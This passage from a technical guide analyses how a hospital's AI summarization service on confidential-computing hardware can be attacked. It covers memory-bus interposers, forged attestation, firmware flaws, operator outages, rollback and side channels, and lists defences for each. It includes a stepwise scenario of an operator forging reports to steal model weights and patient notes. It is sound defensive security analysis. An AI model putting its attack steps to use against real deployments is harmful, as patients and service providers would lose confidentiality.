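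Intel's certificate for the PCK is genuine, so whatever the PCK signs looks genuine too. The researchers used the PCK to approve their own signing keys, which let them sign any TDX report on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on TEEs, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes. It adds that a forged report with nonsensical software measurements still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

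Better protection for the PCK would not be enough. In a separate demonstration, the group extracted an application's private key directly from its enclave without attacking Intel's key.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the group recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a CVM. AMD had added a feature that hides a CVM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but a device on the memory bus can still read it. The OpenSSL code's timing does not depend on the secret, but that does not help when the attacker recognizes the values themselves. The group did not report forging AMD attestation reports, but anyone who steals the private key for the hospital's connection can pose as the server.

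### Where the hospital's notes would go

Suppose that the software company has rented an Intel server and the hosting operator is dishonest.

1. The operator fits an interposer to one of its servers, extracts the PCK and removes the device.
2. It starts an ordinary virtual machine, whose memory it can read, and loads the software company's program into it.
3. The company's key service asks for proof before it releases the key to the model weights. The operator sends a forged CPU report that lists the expected software, together with a real GPU report from another computer. The service releases the key, and the operator now has the weights.
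4. The hospital's client sends a fresh random number and asks for reports. The operator passes the number to a genuine GPU in confidential mode, perhaps in the next rack, and gets back a valid report that contains it.
5. The client checks both reports. The certificates lead back to Intel and NVIDIA, the software hash is right, the random number is fresh and the GPU's firmware matches NVIDIA's reference values.
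6. The client encrypts a patient note for the key in the forged report. The ordinary virtual machine decrypts it, the operator copies it, and the model returns a normal summary.

The hospital would not notice. The random number rules out an old GPU report but not a fresh one from a different machine. NVIDIA's service can check the CPU and GPU reports together, but this shows only that each report is valid.

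Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the central steps on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software containers under TDX, by presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. The hospital's service would differ mainly in size. An operator impersonating an eight-GPU server would need eight genuine GPU reports, which one idle server of the same model could probably supply.

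The thief could also be someone other than the operator. Without further checks, a PCK stolen from any current TDX server will work, including a server the thief bought. An outsider would still have to get the hospital's client to connect to the wrong machine, whereas the operator already controls the network around the server.

### Other attacks on memory modules

TEE.fail followed two attacks on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, attacked SGX by passively recording bus traffic and using a dictionary of ciphertexts, as TEE.fail later did. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, it took under 45 minutes. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, was an active attack. Its interposer made two addresses point to the same physical memory, which gave the attacker read and write access to SGX-protected data. KU Leuven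 reports that the device cost less than 50 euros.

| Attack | Disclosed | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | Discards chosen writes | $159 |

Battering RAM built on BadRAM, a 2024 attack that needed no interposer. Each memory module has a small chip that reports the module's capacity to the computer. BadRAM altered that chip so the module reported twice its real capacity, and the extra addresses pointed to memory already in use. heise online's *BadRAM* reported that AMD's server processors gave attackers more options than Intel's. Both companies issued software fixes, but Battering RAM bypassed them because its interposer can behave normally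 at first and redirect addresses later.

DDRop is the most recent of these attacks and the most worrying for a GPU server. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, made a small board that runs at the full speed of DDR5 memory, whereas earlier devices had to slow the bus down. It makes selected writes disappear, and the processor goes on using the old data. AES-XTS cannot detect this because old data decrypt as well as new data do. On TDX the researchers used the missing writes to take control of the tables that map a CVM's memory. From there they had two ways to attack:

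- They could switch another customer's CVM into debug mode, which succeeded about half the time per attempt, read its memory in plaintext and restore the original state. The CVM kept running, and its attestation status did not change.
- They could start a CVM of their own with a backdoor and overwrite its recorded software measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's own firmware then signed the false report.

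Intel offers a stronger memory setting, cryptographic integrity, which adds tags that reveal some kinds of tampering. It blocks the first DDRop attack but not the second, and it does not protect against a device that only reads memory traffic, as in TEE.fail. A software company with Intel servers should still require it, since it protects running CVMs against the cheaper active attacks. Intel lists it for its fifth-generation Xeon and for Xeon 6 processors with performance cores.

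The attacker installs DDRop once, which takes minutes, and can do everything else in software. The researchers have published the board design and firmware, so a technician who wants to use the attack does not have to develop them.

### What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA promise

Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the protection that AES-XTS offers, and that it had stated this limit in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the same position for DDR5. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption on current CPUs.

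AMD likewise considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP and plans no mitigation, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It gave a similar answer in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to a report from a team that included several of Battering RAM's authors. Intel and AMD also put DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

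NVIDIA's white paper promises protection against interposers on DDR memory. That protection depends on Intel's and AMD's encryption, and both companies exclude this attack from their threat models, so customers using their servers should treat NVIDIA's goal as unmet.

Chuang and colleagues object that many deployments use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, while the server versions of these TEEs rely on the operator for physical security. They don't accuse the CPU makers of hiding this limit. Excluding physical attacks does little harm if the hospital fears a remote administrator who never enters the building, but it removes the main adversary from the threat model if the hospital fears the company that owns the building.

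This changes the advice on physical custody, because attacking the CPU's memory slots takes far less skill than opening a GPU package, and the parts cost less than a single GPU. A hospital whose main worry is the operator therefore needs custody of the server even if nobody attacks the GPU.

### Software flaws that broke CVM isolation

Some attacks on CVMs need no physical access. Several recent ones involve AMD SEV-SNP's Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory. A security processor on the chip sets up the table when the server starts. If an attacker disturbs that step, the hypervisor can access memory that should be closed to it.

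*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) recounts that RMPocalypse did this by exploiting a gap in the coordination between the CPU's cores and the security processor. In April 2026, ETH Zurich researchers disclosed Fabricked, which attacks the chip's internal network. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that the motherboard firmware, which the operator controls, configures part of this network and should then lock the settings. The researchers' firmware skipped the lock and kept the security processor's writes from taking effect. The server then reported a successful start even though the table was empty. The hypervisor could forge reports or put a CVM into debug mode after it had passed attestation. The method worked every time.

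AMD assigned Fabricked the identifier CVE-2025-54510 and issued firmware updates covering Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. Five months after the disclosure, *Mior* (2026) achieved the same result with a different attack, which redirected the security processor's memory requests to a device under the attacker's control.

A firmware update protects the hospital only if its verifier rejects reports from older firmware, so the policy needs a minimum version that somebody raises after each new flaw. Attackers can get around that minimum on AMD's Zen 3 "Milan" processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracts the root seed for the report-signing key on these chips. AMD derives that key from the chip's secret and the firmware version, so an attacker with the seed can compute the key for a version that the server does not run and sign a report listing updates that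 nobody installed. Excluding Milan servers is safer.

Firmware from AMD also does not control what the operator passes to the CVM at start-up. The host supplies tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain small programs that the CVM's kernel runs. In an attack called BadAML, such a program reads and writes the CVM's private memory. Edgeless Systems, a confidential computing company, reproduced the attack on SEV-SNP. The software company has to either build its image to restrict what those programs may do or choose a platform that includes the tables in the measurements. Intel's CVM firmware can measure the tables, but according to the Ritual engineer's essay, Google publishes no signed reference values to compare the measurements with.

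Intel's SGX and TDX have also had security problems, including privilege-escalation flaws and attacks on attestation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Some attacks on CVMs also use timing, which the operator can observe from outside.

### Accepting only known machines

A forged report still reveals which CPU the stolen key came from. Intel's certificate for the PCK contains an identifier for that CPU, and the thief cannot change it without invalidating Intel's signature. So a verifier that accepts only CPUs on a list will reject a report signed with a key from any other CPU. This is the most useful addition to ordinary attestation, because the attacker must now extract a key from one of the listed servers instead of any server.

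*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) turns the list into certificates. The organization that manages a server reads its CPU identifier and signs a certificate for it. The customer's verifier does the usual attestation, then checks that the identifier in the report matches the one in the certificate. Sakurai, who works at the confidential computing company Acompany, tested a prototype for Intel, AMD and Arm processors, though the Arm version had to run in emulation. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel servers.

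Intel and AMD have narrower versions. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, a server's owner signs the server's identifier. AMD can issue a cloud provider a signing key tied to that provider, which then appears in the reports from its servers. Intel's scheme covers only Intel TEEs, and AMD's seems open only to cloud providers.

All three depend on the endorser being honest. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's own machines. An operator that signs certificates for its servers can put an interposer in one of them, so its signature protects the hospital only from outsiders who pose as the operator. To guard against the operator, the hospital or the software company would have to compile the list itself, from machines that it or an auditor has inspected and that the operator cannot physically access afterwards.

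What a customer can get today depends on the provider. The Ritual engineer's essay compared them after the attacks of 2025:

| Provider | Signed proof that the machine is the provider's | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Yes | The CPU's report measures Microsoft's own software layer; the customer's system appears only in a second report |
| Google Cloud, ordinary CVMs | No | Google's published firmware would produce the same report in a private laboratory |
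| AWS Nitro | Yes | Everything rests on trust in AWS |
| OVH and OpenMetal | No | Their customers would need Intel's ownership scheme or their own list |

Google was reportedly working on tying attestation reports to its own machines, and its separate service for running containers already issues Google-signed tokens. Intel's verification service, which some Google customers can use, can confirm that a CPU is genuine but not that it is in a Google building.

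### Evidence of location

Guards, cameras and strict access rules make an interposer much harder to install, so some schemes try to prove where a server is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), by Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, links the CVM's report to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores keys and records the software a machine has started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, so the link proves that the CVM runs on the provider's hardware. Sakurai objects that this adds the TPM's own weaknesses, and cites the design's reported delays of roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds per TPM report. The delay is tolerable for the hospital because it would occur once per check, not with every note.

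Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, check in person that a CPU is where the provider says it is and record this in a shared registry. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, this was the only method in operation, and it does not scale well because somebody has to visit every CPU. A visit also confirms the CPU's location only on that day.

Measuring response times is an easier but weaker check. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server that answers within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses timing only to reject false claims of location, which is easier than proving a true one. Timing does little to protect against a stolen key, because the thief can run the fake server in the claimed city or even in the same building.

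Knowing a server's location also doesn't protect against legal compulsion. The essay ranks an interposer as a "loud" attack because several people have to know about it, and considers a secret government order to the provider much quieter. The US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, and such a letter can forbid the provider from telling its customer. A hospital worried about this needs to consider which country's laws apply to the operator, as well as the operator's physical security.

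### Linking the CPU and GPU reports

The software company can at least bind the GPU's report to the CPU's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that collects the GPU's report inside the CVM and places it in a field of the CPU's report that the software can fill freely. Intel's signature then covers both, so a host can't swap in another GPU report on the way to the verifier. This doesn't stop TEE.fail, because someone who can forge CPU reports can put a borrowed GPU report in that field.

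In a stronger design, the GPU would sign the identity of the CVM it has exchanged keys with. The operator could then no longer use a GPU report from the next rack and would have to attach a genuine confidential GPU to its fake CVM. This would make the attack more expensive, but the notes would still pass through the fake CVM in plaintext as long as the CPU's report can be false.

The same applies to TDISP, an industry protocol that a CVM uses to verify a device on the PCIe bus, lock its settings and admit it to the CVM's protected memory. TDISP gives the CVM good evidence about the GPU beside it, but the remote customer still learns this from the CPU's report. Intel's version, TDX Connect, is among the extensions the company confirmed in October 2026, when it said it would drop SGX after its next server processors. Intel also promised better attestation but gave no dates for it or the extensions.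 TDX attestation currently depends on an SGX program, so Intel will presumably have to change how it signs reports. If memory encryption stays deterministic, an interposer could still read secrets from the CVM itself.

### Where the encrypted connection ends

A hospital can also connect to the wrong machine even when every report is genuine. Its client must verify that the encrypted connection ends inside the CVM that produced the report. Services often do this with attested TLS, which ties the report to TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert such connections to another server. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented relaying. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697,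 affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems.

Sakurai is less pessimistic. If the report contains the server's certificate and not just a random number, a relay succeeds only when the attacker has stolen a private key, which normally takes a physical attack. Diverting the client to a second machine with identical software does harm only if the attacker has physical access to that machine. This argument assumes that bugs in the CVM's software do not leak keys, which is a large assumption for a web-facing service. The hospital's client should require the certificate in the report and also check the CPU against the list of known machines.

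### Revocation and short-lived approvals

When a key has leaked, Intel or AMD can revoke the affected CPU's certificate, and verifiers that look up current revocation data will then reject it. But somebody has to discover the theft first, and reports signed with a stolen key show no sign of it. The hospital or the software company can react faster with its own list, because it can remove a server that was sold, repaired or missing for a day without proving an attack. Under Intel's ownership scheme, an SGX factory reset also gives the machine a new identifier, so old endorsements no longer match forged reports made under the old one.

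Repeated attestation lets a decision to revoke a server take effect while the server is running. The software company's key service can issue approvals that expire after an hour or so and renew them only after a new check, instead of checking the server once at start-up. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* repeats attestation about every 72 minutes, so a revoked server loses access to new keys within that time. It keeps whatever it already holds, including weights it has decrypted.

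Renewal cannot detect an attacker who has stolen a signing key, because the attacker can forge each new report as easily as the first. It also misses attacks that leave the report unchanged, such as DDRop's switch to debug mode. Its main value is limiting how long a mistake on the list or outdated firmware puts new notes at risk.

### Terms to set before the first note

The software company should give the hospital the CPU and GPU identifiers of the servers it rents, and both the hospital's client and the company's key service should reject any other server. If only the client checks, an impostor can still obtain the weights. Any change to the list should need approval from someone who does not work for the operator.

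The contract should also make the operator report each time anyone opens a listed server or replaces a memory module. A module that comes back from repair could carry an interposer, so the company should take the server off the list until somebody has inspected it. These terms and a minimum firmware version give reasonable protection to a hospital that trusts a large provider's buildings but not every employee, though they are not enough if the provider is the adversary.

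## Planning for an operator that stops or delays the workload

A hospital can confirm that it has reached the right server and still get no answers from it. The hosting operator's hypervisor decides when the confidential virtual machine (CVM) gets CPU time, and the operator also controls the network and the power. Encryption and attestation limit what the operator can learn or change, but they don't prevent it from delaying or stopping the workload.

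According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator "stays trusted for availability", since it can cut the power, block the network or refuse to launch the CVM. "Trusted" here means only that the customer must rely on the operator.

Nertney and Mandakolathur discuss availability mainly in terms of customers harming the host or each other, and NVIDIA's design mostly protects against that. The CPU and the hypervisor's settings restrict which memory a GPU can reach, so a malicious customer can't use a GPU to disrupt another customer's virtual machine. This protects the hospital from other customers on the operator's hardware. The only availability attack the white paper excludes is a hypervisor denying a customer access to its own CVM, so the hospital has to plan for that.

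### How each form looks to the hospital

The operator can withhold service openly or in ways that are hard to notice. The table starts with the most obvious.

| What the operator does | What the hospital notices | Ordinary event with the same symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down the CVM or refuses to start it | No connection | Maintenance, a host reboot |
| Resets a GPU | Errors, then a gap until the service restarts | A driver or hardware fault |
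| Starves the CVM of CPU time | Slow summaries | Heavy load, badly configured software |
| Drops selected requests | Occasional timeouts | An unreliable network route |
| Withholds outgoing reports or logs | Often nothing | A quiet day, a logging fault |

A shutdown is easy to detect, but its cause is hard to establish. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* says every operator's runbook should cover host reboots, CVM restarts and GPU resets, so a single stop proves little about why it happened. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container platform, a CVM that uses several GPUs must take all the GPUs on the server, so stopping that CVM stops work on all eight GPUs and affects the whole service.

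GPUs also fail when no one has interfered with them. NVIDIA reported that version 1.6.0 of its Hopper server firmware made a GPU or NVLink switch more likely to disappear from the PCIe bus during a power cycle, and that only a reboot brought it back. Version 1.7.0 fixed this. The software company can also cause a similar failure by accident. When no program is using the GPU, NVIDIA's driver normally shuts down its connection to the card, which in confidential mode ends the session and forces a reset. NVIDIA's operations guide (2025) therefore recommends persistence mode, a setting that keeps the driver loaded. With it on, the company can rule out this accidental cause when a GPU resets.

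The operator may be able to disrupt the GPU without resetting it. The driver in the CVM sends commands to the GPU System Processor through queues in shared memory. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the commands but leaves the pointers to the next command in plaintext, where the host can change them. An attacker could use this to reorder, repeat or skip commands. The researchers count this as a possible partial loss of integrity, but for the hospital the driver is more likely to stall or crash.

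The operator can starve the GPUs of data because the CPU has to encrypt everything it sends to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that only about one CPU core per GPU does this work at a time, at roughly 10 gigabytes per second. If the operator lets other virtual machines compete for those cores, the GPUs have to wait for data. The operator can also interrupt the CVM to make timing measurements more precise, and the delay alone is enough to degrade the service.

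A slow service is weak evidence of sabotage. In the same benchmark, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1 to 3 percent on well-configured software and by 30 to 40 percent on standard software with unsuitable settings. One early test measured a 16 percent loss instead of the true 2 percent because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. The GPU's utilization reading was 100 percent while it ran slowly. Confidential mode also turns off fine-grained GPU timing and much of NVIDIA's profiling software, so the software company has fewer tools for finding the cause of a slowdown. The company should measure throughput with its exact settings when the service starts, after a clean reboot, and compare later results with that figure.

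The operator can drop selected requests without reading them. It can see an encrypted message's source, arrival time and size, so it can discard messages from one clinic or only the long ones. If the hospital's client retries and succeeds, the dropped request may never be investigated.

Withheld reports are the hardest to notice. If the CVM tries to warn the software company about a failed GPU check or an unexpected login, the warning has to cross the operator's network. An operator that is attacking the service in another way has a strong reason to block it.

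### What a stop destroys

The encryption keys disappear with the session, so nobody can recover what was in the enclave after a stop. Stopping the workload therefore doesn't give the operator any patient notes, but the software company loses any unsaved work.

The summarizing service loses little if the operator stops it. The notes in progress and the KV cache disappear, but the hospital can resend the originals. The client should keep each note until its summary arrives and give the note an identifier, so that a repeated request doesn't put two summaries in a patient's record.

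Restarting the workload is harder than keeping it running because it involves more parties. The new CVM needs the key to the model weights from the key service, and it may need current revocation data for its attestation. The operator can block either connection. The software company can also disable the key, and NVIDIA's acceptance tests require the service to stay down in that case. Someone other than the operator may therefore have caused a failed restart.

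### Initialization vectors that run out

Confidential mode can also crash a workload without any attacker. Each message between the CVM and the GPU uses up an initialization vector, which can't safely be reused with the same key. Once the vectors run out, transfers fail. NVIDIA (2024) warned that this would crash the application in its release notes for the H100's first general release of confidential mode. The software could not replace a key while running, so the customer had to restart the CVM.

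Key replacement, usually called key rotation, now prevents this crash only in some modes. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still listed the crash for Hopper's eight-GPU mode, which cannot replace its keys. Single-GPU Blackwell, on both the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, could not replace them either. That leaves single-GPU Hopper, where replacing the keys often enough should avoid the crash. The white paper from the same month describes key replacement as automatic and mentions no exceptions, so the release notes are the safer guide. The notes don't settle the question for eight-GPU Blackwell, because they predate the driver with which a user in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* got eight B200s working. The software company should ask NVIDIA about the exact driver version it uses.

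How soon the vectors run out depends on how many of their 96 bits count messages, which the release notes don't specify. A 96-bit counter would last more than 10¹⁵ years at a million messages per second, so the warning implies that only part of the vector counts messages. A 32-bit counter, for example, would allow about 4.3 billion messages. The Blackwell benchmark recorded about 517 kilobytes per encrypted transfer, so constant traffic at 10 gigabytes per second would use about 19,000 vectors per second and exhaust a 32-bit counter in 2.6 days. At 100 small transfers per second, it would last 16 months.

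Scheduled restarts of the CVM prevent this crash in every mode that lacks key replacement. Hopper's eight-GPU mode already needs such restarts to get fresh keys. The software company should agree on the times with the hospital, so that nobody mistakes a planned restart for interference by the operator.

### How often to save a long job

Suppose the software company also uses the hospital's archived notes to fine-tune the model, in a separate CVM on another of the operator's servers. The job takes weeks and periodically saves a checkpoint, an encrypted copy of its state from which it can resume. Each save pauses training for 5 minutes. Random faults interrupt the job once a day on average.

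Let C be the time for one save, M the average time between interruptions and T the working time between saves. The fraction of time lost is roughly

C/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is work that the job has to repeat, because a random interruption falls on average halfway between two saves. In 1974 John Young published a formula for the interval that makes the sum smallest:

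T = √(2CM) = √(2 × 5 × 1,440) = 120 minutes

In a day, 12 saves take one hour and the interruption wastes another hour on average, so the job loses 2 hours in 24, or about 8 percent. Restarting takes additional time. Confidential mode adds a further 10 to 13 percent overhead to eight-GPU training, according to the Blackwell benchmark.

Young's formula assumes that interruptions are independent of saves. A hostile operator can see when a save starts, because a large burst of encrypted data leaves the CVM for a disk or the network, and can stop the CVM before the burst ends. The job then restarts from the previous checkpoint and loses another two hours of work in the same way. About 12 such stops a day prevent any progress. Saving at random times does not help, because the operator can still see the burst.

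An operator that wants to avoid suspicion might stop the job only once a day. The job loses a whole interval of work at each stop instead of half, so the fraction lost is C/T + T/M. The best interval becomes √(CM), about 85 minutes, and the loss rises to about 12 percent, which most customers could tolerate.

The damage therefore depends much more on the number of stops than on the save interval. With a save every 10 minutes, the operator would have to stop the job nearly 100 times a day to prevent all progress, which is too often to look accidental. But the saves alone would take a third of the time. A better approach is to set a limit on unexplained stops and move the job to another provider when the operator exceeds it. Moving requires a checkpoint that the operator cannot delete, so the CVM should send each checkpoint to storage the operator does not control and count it as saved only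 after that storage confirms it.

### Rollback to an old checkpoint

An operator that can't alter a job's checkpoints can still choose which one the job restarts from. The enclave seals its checkpoints, encrypting them with a key available only to an enclave running approved software. The authentication tag shows that such an enclave wrote the file and that nobody has altered it since, but an old checkpoint passes this check as well as the newest one. In a rollback attack, the operator hides the newest file and lets the job restart from an older one. The message counters that prevent replay between the CVM and the GPU don't help, because they are lost when the session ends.

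A rollback only delays the fine-tuning job, unless the saved state also records decisions. For example, if a patient withdraws consent, the software company adds that patient's notes to an exclusion list. A CVM restored from an earlier checkpoint has the old list and will train on those notes again. A rollback could also restore a dismissed employee's access.

The remedy is a counter that the operator cannot reset:

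1. The CVM writes a checkpoint that contains the next number, say 42 after 41, and waits for the storage to confirm it.
2. It sends the number and a hash of the checkpoint to a counter service outside the operator's control. The service accepts 42 only if its current value is 41.
3. Once the service has confirmed the change, the CVM may delete checkpoint 41.
4. After a restart, the new CVM asks the service for the current number and hash. As in attestation, the signed answer must repeat a fresh random number. The CVM refuses any checkpoint that doesn't match.

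If the operator stops the CVM between steps 1 and 2, the job resumes from checkpoint 41, which still exists. The rule in step 2 also helps if the operator starts two copies of the job from the same checkpoint, because only one of them can register number 42.

The software company's key service is a sensible place for this counter, since a restarted CVM has to contact it anyway. The company must take care with backups, because restoring an old one would reset the counter. If the CVM can't reach the service, it must not start. The operator can still cause an outage by blocking the connection, but it can't make the CVM accept old data.

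### Heartbeats from outside

The hospital needs its own record of outages because some of the error messages in NVIDIA's list of failure modes come from software that the operator runs, such as the program that launches the CVM. A refusal recorded by the verifier or the key service is better evidence, provided that these run outside the operator's systems.

A heartbeat is a test request sent at regular intervals. The hospital's client can send one every minute containing a random number, which the enclave signs and returns. The client can time the reply on the hospital's own clock. Test requests should match real notes in size and destination. Otherwise the operator can recognize them, let them through and drop the real notes.

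Heartbeats can also expose missing messages. If the client numbers its notes, the enclave can list in each reply the note numbers it has received since the previous reply. It can also number its own log entries and report the latest number. A gap then shows that a note or log entry is missing. If the replies stop, the hospital can no longer assume that a lack of new log entries means there was nothing to log.

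To identify selective dropping, the hospital can compare failure rates. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 normally fails and that 5 of 100 notes from one clinic fail in a day. If failures were independent, the chance of 5 or more would be below one in ten million, but they often aren't, because one faulty router can affect a whole clinic. The hospital should therefore resend the notes over a different route that hides where they come from. If they get through, either the first route was faulty or someone was dropping notes by address, and the hospital can ask the operator to explain.

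### When a required report is missing

The hospital's client should treat a missing attestation report like a failed one and send no notes. NVIDIA's acceptance tests apply the same rule to the software company's systems. If the data needed for attestation have expired, the check must fail before the key service releases a key. If the key service is down, the workload must stop with a clear error. The software company can run these tests by deliberately breaking each part before the first patient note arrives, and keep the verifier's decisions and the key service's records as evidence.

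Regular reports need a deadline. For instance, the hospital could stop sending notes if no signed heartbeat reply has arrived for ten minutes. This prevents the operator from blocking the warnings while the hospital keeps sending notes. It also lets the operator shut the service down by blocking a few small messages, but the operator could already do that by cutting the power.

The greater danger is that, during an outage, someone may propose sending notes to a server that has not passed attestation, or letting the operator's technicians log in to the CVM to find the fault. An operator that wants the data could cause an outage to prompt such a response. NVIDIA's tests include attempts to log in, attach a debugger or copy the virtual machine's memory, and each attempt must either fail or follow an emergency procedure that exposes no model or keys. The hospital should decide in advance whether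 to switch to a replacement service that passes the same checks or keep the notes in the hospital and have clinicians read them without summaries.

### A second provider and a contract

Only a second provider can restore the service while the first operator refuses to run it. The software company needs a copy of the encrypted weights at the second provider, reference values for that provider's hardware and a list of that provider's approved machines. The key service should run outside both providers.

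The standby is expensive for a model that needs several GPUs. A multi-GPU CVM takes every GPU on the server, so the company has to rent a whole eight-GPU machine rather than two or three spare GPUs. It can avoid paying for an idle server by splitting normal traffic between the two providers, with enough capacity at each for urgent notes. Using both every day also confirms that they work. A company that looks for a replacement only after an outage may accept weaker hardware, such as AMD's Milan processors, which NVIDIA's container platform supports even though their attestation reports can be forged.

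A contract can't keep the server running, but it can make stopping it costly. The hospital or the software company should ask for these terms:

- advance notice of maintenance, and a written reason for every other stop within a day
- a monthly limit on unannounced stops, after which the customer may leave without penalty
- outage times taken from the customer's heartbeats instead of the operator's logs

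Refunds usually cover part of the rent, not the cost of delayed treatment. NVIDIA accepts no responsibility for that cost either. The notices in its white paper and release notes state that its products are not designed for medical equipment or for uses where a failure could reasonably be expected to injure someone. Urgent care at the hospital should therefore never have to wait for a summary.

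## Measuring what the hosting operator can still observe

Stopping the service tells the operator nothing about the notes in it, so an operator that wants information has more reason to keep the service running and watch.

Encryption hides the words of a note, but the operator can still observe the ciphertext's length, timing, order relative to other messages and location in memory. AES-GCM produces one byte of ciphertext for each byte of plaintext and adds a tag of fixed length. So if the hospital sends a 3,000-byte discharge letter, the operator sees a message of slightly more than 3,000 bytes reach the CVM, followed by a burst of data to the GPU. The model then writes its summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually with tens of milliseconds between tokens. If the server fetches each token from the GPU as it appears, the operator can count the transfers and estimate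 the summary's length.

Memory encryption has the same limit. The CPU encrypts the CVM's data, but the hypervisor assigns the CVM's memory pages and shares the CPU's caches with it, so the hypervisor can learn which addresses a program uses. Transfer sizes and times give the operator a rough picture of the hospital's activity. Addresses are more dangerous because they can reveal the text itself.

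### Traffic between the CVM and the GPU

Gu and colleagues measured what a host can see of this traffic on a server with AMD CPUs, where one H100 was assigned to a CVM. They logged what NVIDIA's open-source drivers sent and then, acting as the operator, read the shared memory from the hypervisor. They found six routes between the CVM and the GPU.

| Route | What the host can see | What an attacker might do with it |
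|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GPU System Processor | Queue pointers and message headers | Track commands; reorder, repeat or skip them |
| Memory transfers through the same processor | Time taken | Guess the size of a transfer |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | A pointer that advances with each fault | Count faults, which are rare |
| Movement of memory pages between CPU and GPU | Command queue and completion signals of the set-up channel | Point the GPU at other commands, though it checks signatures |
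| Memory wiping | Wipe commands and completion signals | Watch wipes, fake their completion |
| Programs in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU computing | Unknown | Unknown |

On the first route, the host sees the queue pointers and each command's header, which gives a sequence number and the number of queue slots the command takes up. The host can find these headers easily because shared memory holds a table of 129 addresses that leads to the queues, and the table's first entry is its own address. An attacker can search for a page that begins with its own address, which takes at most about 17 million comparisons for a CVM with 64 GB of memory.

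The researchers found these structures by dumping memory from the hypervisor, so the exposure is certain, but its consequences are less certain. They could name 1,588 command types because they took the codes from NVIDIA's development kit and logged the commands inside the CVM before encryption, whereas the operator has only the headers. Gu and colleagues believe that an operator could identify some commands from the slot count with high accuracy, but they give no success rate. They also describe how an attacker could change the queue pointers, but do not report trying it.

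For the second route, they recorded all 4,394 transfers during one CVM's lifetime, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time because most of it was the fixed overhead of sending a command. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones, learning at most one bit per transfer. The researchers timed the transfers by intercepting them in the driver, and an operator timing them from outside would probably get noisier results. The route also carries the driver's own reads and writes, while copy engines handle bulk data, so this leak reveals little about patients. Gu and colleagues recommend that NVIDIA make these commands take constant time or add random delays.

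The unprotected completion signals come from SEC2, the GPU's security processor, which can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. Newer drivers have two keys reserved for memory wiping. One signs the wipe commands, and the other was unused when the researchers looked. They guess NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt the commands, but that would not protect the signals SEC2 sends back.

Patient notes travel by the CUDA route. NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code of the CUDA runtime or its user-mode driver, so Gu and colleagues could observe them only from the outside, by seeing which keys CUDA fetched and intercepting its calls to the OpenSSL encryption library. They describe their account of how CUDA protects its commands and program arguments as speculation. They found no leak of user data on this route, but they couldn't check what remains outside the encryption.

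The host can also read some of the H100's control registers in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues scanned them and found 1,042 fields that still returned values. Blocked registers return zero, so an attacker cannot distinguish them from unused ones. The researchers read each field once per mode, so the scan can't show whether any of these values changes with the workload. Reading the fields repeatedly while a model processes known notes would show whether any do.

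Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team but do not mention a reply. The software company should ask NVIDIA which driver versions, if any, encrypt the queue headers and protect the completion signals.

### How a host follows a CVM

The operator can learn more from the CPU than from the GPU traffic. Intel's TDX prevents the host from reading a CVM's page tables, but lets it block pages temporarily, which hosts need for moving memory around. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, turned this function into a way of tracing the CVM:

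1. The host asks Intel's trusted firmware to block the pages it wants to watch.
2. When the CVM touches one of them, the CPU pauses the CVM and gives the host the page's address.
3. The host records the address, unblocks the page and lets the CVM continue.
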